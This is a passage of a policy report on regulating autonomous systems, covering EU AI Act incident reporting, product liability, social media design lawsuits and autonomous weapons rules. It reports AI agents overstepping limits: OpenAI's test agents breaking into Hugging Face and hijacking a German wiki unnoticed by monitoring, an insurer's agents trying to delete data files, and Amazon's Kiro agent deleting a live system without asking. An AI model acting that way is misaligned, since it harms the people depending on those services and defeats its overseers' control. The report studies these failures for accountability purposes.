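| 8 | 116 | +11 | 49 |
| 9 | 114 | +9 | 58 |

The worst month has 121 errors, so the ordinary alarm never sounds. The running total passes 50 in month 9. By then, the company has made 93 more errors than normal over seven months.

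If the true error rate stayed at 1%, this chart would give a false alarm less than once in 60 years, so the company could use a more sensitive setting. An alarm set at 30 would have sounded in month 7, but it would also give a false alarm about once a decade.

The chart also shows when the company learned of the problem, which matters because legal deadlines for reporting harm run from the day someone becomes aware of it.

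### Reporting serious incidents

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a copy of the law's text, gives these deadlines:

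| Type of incident | Latest time to report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries | 2 days |

These deadlines are maximums. The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system probably caused the harm, and it can send an incomplete report first.

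Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a bank or police force that discovers a serious incident should tell the system's provider within 24 hours, and must take over the provider's duties if it gets no answer within another 24. The provider then investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, for example by overwriting logs.

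The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing the system from the market. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them, such as equality regulators. Under the 2026 amendment, those bodies can obtain the provider's documentation through the authority. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

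The European Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by August 2025 but published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. The draft is not binding, and the final text may differ.

It is also unclear whether the reporting duty has begun. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but kept the original date of 2 August 2026 for Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists both articles as in force since then for AI in regulated products. But a provider could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, in December 2027 or August 2028. That argument looks strong, so authorities may receive few reports before then.

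Many of the organisations in this report are already subject to other reporting laws. EU cybersecurity law requires network operators to send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. Banks report major computer failures under a separate financial law. To avoid duplication, the AI Act requires providers with equivalent reporting duties under other laws to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Article 73, the Act's incident-reporting rule, does not cover trading algorithms or social media feeds because the Act does not list them as high-risk.

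### The delay before anyone knows

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July. OpenAI had found out only the day before. A legal reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened the week in which OpenAI did not know.

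In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Outside researchers discovered the takeover after all monitoring had missed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future breaches may not be. One possible gap, according to The Next Web, is that the reporting duties begin once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the breach was never released.

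### Harm without an incident

These two cases involved an event that someone could discover, but a gradual harm may never produce one. The Commission's draft treats an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to meet the provider's documented performance. A significant drop in accuracy qualifies, but a credit model that wrongly refuses people with short credit histories may be working as documented, and so may not qualify.

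The fundamental rights category partly avoids this problem. The draft limits it to significant breaches on a large scale, and one of its examples is a credit scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods. This exclusion is a pattern across many decisions, so a provider might have to report it even though nothing went wrong on any particular day.

However, a lender that never compares refusal rates between neighbourhoods will not become aware of the pattern, and its 15 days will never start. The reporting duty therefore depends on how well the lender monitors its decisions. Li and colleagues describe a related problem inside organisations. A failure with a clear record is easy to reproduce and assign to a team, but a concern that needs months of observation may never enter the same workflow.

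Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance for assuming that one system causes each incident in a single occurrence. They cite the Flash Crash and Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit agreement. They want the guidance to recognise harm that arises from interactions between systems. The change is sensible, but it would not cover either example, because neither fuel pricing nor share trading is on the Act's high-risk list.

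The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a broader definition that the Commission could borrow. It counts a "circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm as an AI incident, and uses "AI hazard" for an event that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Act does not require anyone to report hazards, so the attempt by the insurer's agents to delete data files during testing would not have been reportable.

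### Voluntary databases and under-reporting

Voluntary public collections include the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors maintain, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Both rely heavily on news coverage. They are useful for finding examples of a type of failure but poor for estimating how often it happens, because a harm that no journalist notices is unlikely to appear. A count of entries can also mislead, because one entry might describe a single schoolboy handcuffed over a bag of crisps and another the thousands of people whom Michigan's computer system wrongly accused of fraud.

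Nobody has reliably estimated what share of AI incidents these databases miss. Hospitals give some idea of how large the gap could be, because researchers can compare incident reports with patients' medical records. The US health department's inspector general did this in 2012 and found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of harmful events. Staff often did not realise that they should report an event. Gradual harm from software is probably harder to recognise than an injury to a patient.

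### What aviation does differently

Aviation safety bodies collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

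The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and it did not involve a crime or an accident.

A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents, including the Uber crash in Arizona. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone. The regulator has to respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. American law keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to be guarded.

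Under the AI Act, by contrast, providers report to an authority that can punish them. This lets the authority act quickly, but also gives providers a reason to interpret "serious incident" narrowly. The two approaches can work together, as they do in aviation, where the regulator still enforces its rules.

Parts of aviation's reporting system would transfer badly because it relies on pilots noticing their own near misses, and a refused borrower does not know that the lending model misjudged people like him. Employees are a better source of reports. A confidential channel could have helped a call-centre worker at Optus whose script did not let them escalate a customer's failed emergency call, and it could help a bank reviewer who keeps seeing the same doubtful refusal. Fifty reports like the reviewer's from different banks that use the same model would be worth investigating, even though one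 proves little.

### Proposals and objections

Li and colleagues want developers to study what happens to users and institutions over time, as well as testing individual outputs. The resources required are a serious objection, since the largest independent experiment on social media feeds needed over 9,000 people and several months to detect a small effect. Such studies make most sense for systems that affect the same people repeatedly.

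Privacy is a harder problem, because studying discrimination usually requires knowing who belongs to which group. The 2026 amendment allows operators to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It specifically mentions feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. But nobody else may access the data under this provision, and the operator must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These protections are reasonable, though they seem to rule out long-term studies by outsiders. The amendment also does not require most operators to look for bias.

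Outside researchers could still learn a lot from less sensitive records, because they often need a system's outcomes rather than its code. Aquilina and colleagues measured the cost of trading races from an exchange's messages without seeing any firm's algorithm. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from large platforms, and lenders could offer similar access on secure computers from which nobody can copy individual records. Companies object that access would expose trade secrets, and a bank has good reason not to publish its fraud filter's rules. If a dispute depends on the code, a court or regulator can examine it in private, as the EU's top court required in the Austrian credit case.

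Some proposals call for a permanent body to investigate AI failures, like the safety boards that investigate transport accidents. At present, operators often control investigations into their own failures. Optus's board commissioned the review of the company's emergency-call failure, and Facebook declined to explain the bug in its audit tool. A permanent investigator would cost money even in years with few failures, and would need expertise in fields as different as banking and telecoms. Borrowing staff from existing regulators would reduce both problems.

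The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, now has many of the necessary powers over the systems it supervises. It can inspect premises, order a company to keep data and explain its system, appoint independent experts, and recover its costs when it finds a breach. But it can also fine companies, so they will probably treat its investigators as opponents. Its exclusive powers do not cover critical infrastructure or AI systems that financial institutions provide, which national authorities still supervise.

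Arnold and Llerena draw a more modest lesson from the Hugging Face breach and call for better information-sharing requirements. But a system that collects confidential reports for learning has different needs from one that collects evidence for punishment, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that existing proposals have different and even conflicting goals. To address gradual harm, the body running either system would need the power to open an inquiry when a trend crosses a limit, without waiting for an accident.

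## Liability for harm

Liability law can make an operator or supplier compensate people harmed by an autonomous system. Inquiries and incident reports can help prevent further failures, but they do not provide compensation.

### One frozen account

Suppose a bank's fraud software wrongly flags a customer's first salary from a new employer as stolen money and freezes her account. Nobody at the bank looks at the case for two weeks. She pays her rent late and loses €150 in fees and interest.

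| Legal route | Who brings the case | What they must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The customer | Carelessness, a loss and a causal link | Possible, if she can get the bank's records |
| Strict product liability | The customer | A defect, a type of damage the law covers and a causal link | Fails, because she lost only money |
| Regulatory penalty | A regulator | That the bank broke a rule | The bank may pay a fine, but not to her |

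Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take. One wrong freeze does not prove negligence, because even a careful bank's filter stops many legitimate payments. The customer would have a stronger case if she challenged the two-week delay, or an update that the bank never tested, but the bank holds the evidence. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so she may have to rely on her contract with the bank.

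Under strict liability, claimants do not have to prove carelessness. The European Union's product liability rules cover only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not count by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand will likewise be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear an agent's losses.

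A regulator can impose a fine without proving that anyone lost money, but the fine usually goes to the state. If the freeze broke the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions, the customer could separately claim compensation under that law, including for distress.

### What the EU directive changes for software

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it online, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A firm that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

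A firm that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They cannot do so if the defect comes from software they still control, or from their failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, which might cover some cases of drift. In most cases they can still escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

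The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the product did not meet a safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. A product that lacks a legally required log can trigger the presumption, so a company could lose its case because of poor record-keeping. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

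EU countries must write the directive into their own laws, and some are late. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Ireland had published no draft law by 4 December, five days before the deadline. Britain's Law Commission proposed similar treatment of software in October 2026 but does not expect to finish its report until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

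### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if they could foresee and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its maker nor its operator can fully foresee and control its behavior, and the machine cannot take responsibility either. The trading programs that learned to compete less aggressively are an example, because nobody instructed them to.

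Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, reply that people still choose a system's goals and permissions, and where it is used. That answers much of the argument. Someone decided to let the trading programs place orders, and could have tested them against one another first. The failures at Knight, Facebook and AWS leave an even smaller gap in accountability, because they came from fixed rules or old code that engineers could have tested.

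After a failure, people often blame the nearest operator. The researcher M. C. Elish calls the operator's role a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Elish drew the idea from well-known accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, but these cases don't establish how common the pattern is.

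Medsker and Virmani apply the idea to an AWS outage in December 2025. Amazon had assigned its coding agent, Kiro, to fix a defect in a service that tracks customers' costs. The agent deleted the live system to rebuild it, without asking anyone, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad. The permissions were a real cause, but Amazon's rule that two people must approve such changes applied only to human engineers, and leaving the agent out of that rule was not any single engineer's mistake.

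The Uber crash in Arizona is a clearer example. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The operator, an Uber employee who had been inattentive, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, although federal investigators had also faulted Uber.

### Holding organisations responsible by rule

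The responsibility gap matters less if the law can make an organisation pay without finding a person at fault. Employers have long had to pay for harm that their staff cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A similar rule for software seems fair, because the organisation chose the system, profits from it and can usually insure against its mistakes.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$812. Holding a company responsible for its system works less well where the law requires a guilty individual, as in prosecutions for war crimes involving autonomous weapons.

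California has banned one version of the airline's defence. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow. A defendant can still dispute causation, or argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do, which is close to Matthias's argument.

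The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mostly leaves compensation to other laws, so it does little for the customer with the frozen account.

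Italy has since adopted some similar measures. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets courts order companies to disclose logs and other evidence about an AI system. This applies to claims based on contract as well as fault, so it could help the bank's customer prove her case. The decree also presumes a causal link if the harm results from a breach of the AI Act. This presumption would help her less, because the Act excludes fraud detection from its list of high-risk systems and so gives the bank few duties to breach.

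### Why gradual harm is hard to sue over

Moffatt had one wrong answer, one company to sue and a known loss. Gradual harm rarely offers a claimant all of these.

The loss may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer, as with 53p on a £10,000 share trade or even the €150 in the account example. Several companies may also have contributed to the harm. If an applicant cannot get a loan because ten lenders use similar models, each lender can blame the other nine.

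Under the EU directive, people have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. But their right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, even if they did not know they had a claim. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

Cause is often the hardest part to prove. In the earlier fraud-filter example, suppose a careless update raised the number of wrongly refused payments from 100,000 a day to 110,000. Nobody can tell which 10,000 refusals the update caused, so the chance that it caused any particular one is one in 11, or about 9%. If a court requires customers to prove that the update more likely than not caused their loss, all 110,000 claims will fail. With only statistics as evidence, nobody could win unless the update had more than doubled the error rate.

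### The trials over social media design

American lawsuits against social media companies show that claims for gradual harm can succeed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects these companies from liability for what their users post, so the claimants challenged the design of the platforms, including autoplay, notifications and endless feeds.

The first personal injury case to reach trial involved a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, who said Instagram and YouTube had contributed to her depression, distorted body image and suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers had to prove that negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, but not that the platforms were the only cause, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media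 as the cause. YouTube said she had spent an average of one minute a day on its endless feed of short videos.

In March 2026, a majority of the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn users. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), so a higher court could still reverse the verdict.

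The verdict is weak evidence that lawsuits can deal with gradual harm in general. Kaley had serious symptoms and said she had been on social media "all day long" as a child. A teenager who slept slightly worse would have little reason to sue. The verdict also came late. Kaley began using YouTube at six, sued in 2023 and won at 20. A jury's view of one person's illness also does not establish a platform's average effect, and the feed experiments found no significant change in adults' well-being.

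Other claimants have mostly settled. Meta reached agreements with two more teenagers in October, which left Snap as the only remaining defendant in their trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Meta paid two teens a combined $7 million, and Bloomberg counted about 9,800 pending cases against the four largest companies (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*).

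### What public enforcement adds

American states have won far more money from Meta than individuals have. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties in March. A judge added $567 million in August after ruling that the company was a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026). Meta is appealing the jury's verdict.

A larger group of states went to trial against Meta on 18 August, seeking up to $1.4 trillion. Meta argued that social media addiction was not a recognised diagnosis. The states settled eight days later. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives the amount as $17.1 billion, although other reports put the maximum at $18 billion. According to Morris, Meta will pay over ten years and will withhold $5.3 billion unless TikTok and YouTube reach similar agreements.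 Florida rejected the deal as too small.

Meta also agreed to change its services. Legal Reader's *Meta Settles Social Media Addiction Suit Ahead of Bellwether Trial* quotes a statement in which Meta describes the terms for teenagers as strict time limits, no access at night and no notifications during school hours. For gradual harm, these changes may matter more than the money, because they could protect teenagers who would never sue. But a settlement does not establish that the old design caused harm, and somebody will have to measure whether the new design helps.

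### Group claims, easier proof and insurance

Group claims make small losses worth pursuing. If 200,000 customers each lose €40, none is likely to sue alone, but together they can claim €8 million. All EU countries must now allow collective consumer claims, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Michigan, people whom the state's computer system had wrongly accused of benefit fraud filed a class action in 2015, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022. A group claim does not solve the problem of proving cause, because a group of refused borrowers would probably include some who would have defaulted.

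Courts could instead award damages in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the loss. In the example of the careless update, the bank would pay each of the 110,000 customers one-eleventh of their loss, which adds up to roughly the harm that the update caused. The 10,000 people harmed by the update would receive too little, and the other 100,000 would receive money for losses it did not cause. But the bank, which would pay nothing under the usual standard of proof, would have a reason to test its next update. California's supreme court accepted a related idea in 1980, when it allowed liability to be divided among drug makers by market share.

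Insurance helps when the company responsible cannot pay. An insurer can also charge more or refuse cover if a firm lets an agent spend money without a cap. Italy's decree lets people with a claim ask a company for details of its liability insurance, which the company must provide within 30 days. They can also sue the insurer directly, up to the limit of the policy.

This works only if the policy covers AI. Insurers have long experience of car crashes, which mostly happen independently, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. An insurer that cannot estimate that risk has a good reason to exclude it. A customer harmed by a small firm's software might then win in court but find that the firm cannot pay.

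## Comparison with the rules for autonomous weapons

Money can roughly make up for a bank freezing a customer's account, but not for a weapon killing someone by mistake. Debate about autonomous weapons has therefore focused more on what a machine may attack and who decides than on compensation. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to an explainer by the Turkish news site Anews, its operator may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones don't meet the definition because a pilot chooses every target, and some weapons that do meet it use no AI.

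### The law that already applies

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to every weapon. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. These duties fall on states and people, so a commander cannot escape them by letting the weapon pick the target.

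The ban on excessive harm is probably the hardest of these rules to program. The value of destroying an ammunition truck depends on the course of the battle, and the software would have to compare that value with the lives of people in the next building. A commander can avoid the problem by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, for example to shoot down missiles over open sea.

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, stresses that this review is a legal obligation for the protocol's members, not just good practice. But each state carries out its own review and does not have to publish the result. A bank also validates its own credit model,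 but a banking supervisor can then inspect the work.

The United States has not joined the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a recent Pentagon memorandum under which legal reviews of anti-drone weapons should take no more than about ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Officials must treat delay as a risk and justify any refusal in writing. Having to justify every refusal gives reviewers a reason to approve, although a fast review is defensible for a weapon that shoots at drones.

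### The American directive

The Pentagon's main policy is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that this does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. The American government has said that the meaning of "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation. A person has to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but the weapon can then find and attack targets by itself. A shorter note from the Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms that the policy does not require a human in the loop.

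Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Tests must include an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off the attack or request further input from the operator. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings later differ substantially from what the officials approved, it needs a new review.

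Weapons exempt from the senior review include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. For those weapons, the human decision depends on an instruction that a commander under pressure may want to change.

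The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum requires reliable and controllable AI, but also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a former marine, questioned whether anyone had analysed the dangers of such a fast rewrite, including attacks on friendly troops and deliberate manipulation by an enemy. Anyone who relies on the 2023 wording should check whether a later version has replaced it.

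### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets and on where and how long they operate, and rules for how people supervise them. In The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, the ICRC's Cordula Droege describes the two prohibitions as red lines, not a ban on all autonomous weapons.

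Under this proposal, a navy could keep a gun that automatically shoots down missiles but could not use a drone that hunts soldiers by their shape or body heat, however accurate the drone was. One reason is that the law protects a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a sensor may not detect the change. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser quoted in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, warned that the technology cannot understand a situation as a person would and is very likely to misidentify targets. The ICRC also objects on moral grounds to machines making life-and-death decisions, and better sensors would not resolve that objection.

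### Meaningful human control

Campaigners began asking for "meaningful human control" over weapons around 2013. The phrase attracted wide support partly because it left open what makes control meaningful. In a 2018 paper, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. If a commander would hold fire because a school bus has entered the area, the weapon must do the same. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that they are morally responsible for its effects.

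Civilian failures illustrate both conditions. The fund's selling program in the Flash Crash failed the tracking condition because it ignored the falling price, which would have made a careful trader slow down. A feed that keeps showing weight-loss videos to someone who presses "not interested" on each one also fails this condition. Knight Capital's router failed the tracing condition as well, since nobody at the firm understood that the abandoned code could still run. The operator of the Uber test car could brake, but her control was mostly formal, which does not satisfy the tracing condition.

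This account does not require a person to approve every action. A ship's missile defence system could fire by itself and still meet both conditions, if it responded only to real threats and the captain understood its limits. A weapon could fail both even with a soldier clicking "approve", if he had no way to check the targets.

The weakness of the tracking and tracing conditions is that neither comes with a measurement. A developer could test tracking by showing the weapon hundreds of scenes in which one important fact changes, such as a soldier dropping his rifle, and counting how often the weapon changes its response. An examiner could test tracing by asking the commander to predict what the weapon would do in twenty unfamiliar situations. A commander who guessed wrong in half of them would not have meaningful control, even if the manual stated otherwise. But no list of scenes can cover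 everything an enemy might try.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

The CCW GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts, spent three years drafting elements of an agreement. In a late draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the group told states not to acquire autonomous weapons that they cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law, and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the final week of talks, the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions, and delegates argued over the section on human judgement and the word "lethality", according to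 Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript.

The countries that reached that consensus still disagreed about what the text meant. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that the references to control created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A country could therefore endorse the text without changing its practices.

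The convention's members then met for their review conference, which is held every five years. Before it began, Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and a third group had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines, to be drafted over five years. On the opening day, 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end, which no other state supported.

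Early on 21 November the conference agreed a compromise. Delegates will "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports, and the expert group will recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, Khaama Press reports. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) quotes a statement in which the ICRC regretted what it called a missed opportunity.

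Opponents of a new protocol, who can veto it, argue that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, so new duties are unnecessary. The law's general principles do apply, but they do not specify how long a weapon may search for targets by itself or how well its commander must understand it, and a protocol could.

Supporters could also pursue a treaty outside the convention. In a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in October, according to a second Anews report. Governments also went outside the convention to agree the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Over 160 states joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states announced they would leave it because of the threat from Russia. A treaty without the main military powers can still influence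 what others buy and sell, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons.

### The AI Act's military exclusion

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act's preamble gives two main reasons: EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is the more suitable framework for military AI.

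The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same image recognition software to an army and a police force, the Act covers the police version. A military system also comes under the Act if someone later uses it for ordinary law enforcement, even temporarily. The boundary is less clear for national security, because an interior ministry could describe surveillance of a protest as either policing or protecting the state.

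The Act's exclusion of military AI would be easier to justify if international law had detailed rules for such systems. The Act currently sets record-keeping and oversight duties for software that ranks job applicants, but it leaves the regulation of target-ranking software to humanitarian law and any national policy its owner has adopted.

### How the two regimes compare

| | Civilian services | Autonomous weapons |
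|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Often small and repeated, sometimes one crash or outage | Mostly death and destruction in one event |
| Main point of control | The permitted use, running limits and review of decisions | The decision to deploy, and limits on target, place and time |
| Testing | By the maker, with some outside checks | By the state that wants the weapon |
| Shutdown | Stop, return to an earlier version or reduce the service | Break off the attack or ask the operator |
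| Responsibility | Mainly companies and public bodies | States, and individuals who commit war crimes |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets and exceptions for police | Classified designs, tests and operations |
| Enforcement | Regulators, courts and fines | Mostly the armed forces themselves |

The contrast in harm has exceptions. A network failure can kill people within a day, and a targeting system can do gradual harm if it misclassifies one vehicle in a hundred over a long war. These errors may go unnoticed because an army often cannot get close enough to a destroyed vehicle to learn who was inside.

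A bank can review a frozen account the next day, but a person who launches an autonomous weapon may have no later chance to correct it, so human control has to come earlier. Even a crew that remains in charge can have too little time to catch an error. In March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to judge the classification, and they shot the jet down, killing both men on board.

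Weapons are harder to test because each trial costs more and the enemy wants them to fail. Suppose a buyer requires 95% confidence that a system makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 uses. The buyer would need to see about 3,000 trials in a row without such an error, because a system with exactly that error rate would pass 3,000 trials only 5% of the time. A payment company can run 3,000 past transactions through its software in minutes. No army will fire 3,000 missiles, so it has to rely on simulation, which is only as good as its assumptions about the enemy. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds that a weapon that keeps learning after its release may no longer behave as it did in tests, and that an enemy could feed it misleading data. Under the American directive, a weapon whose operating state changes through machine learning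 must be tested again, which makes continuous learning in battle hard to reconcile with the rules.

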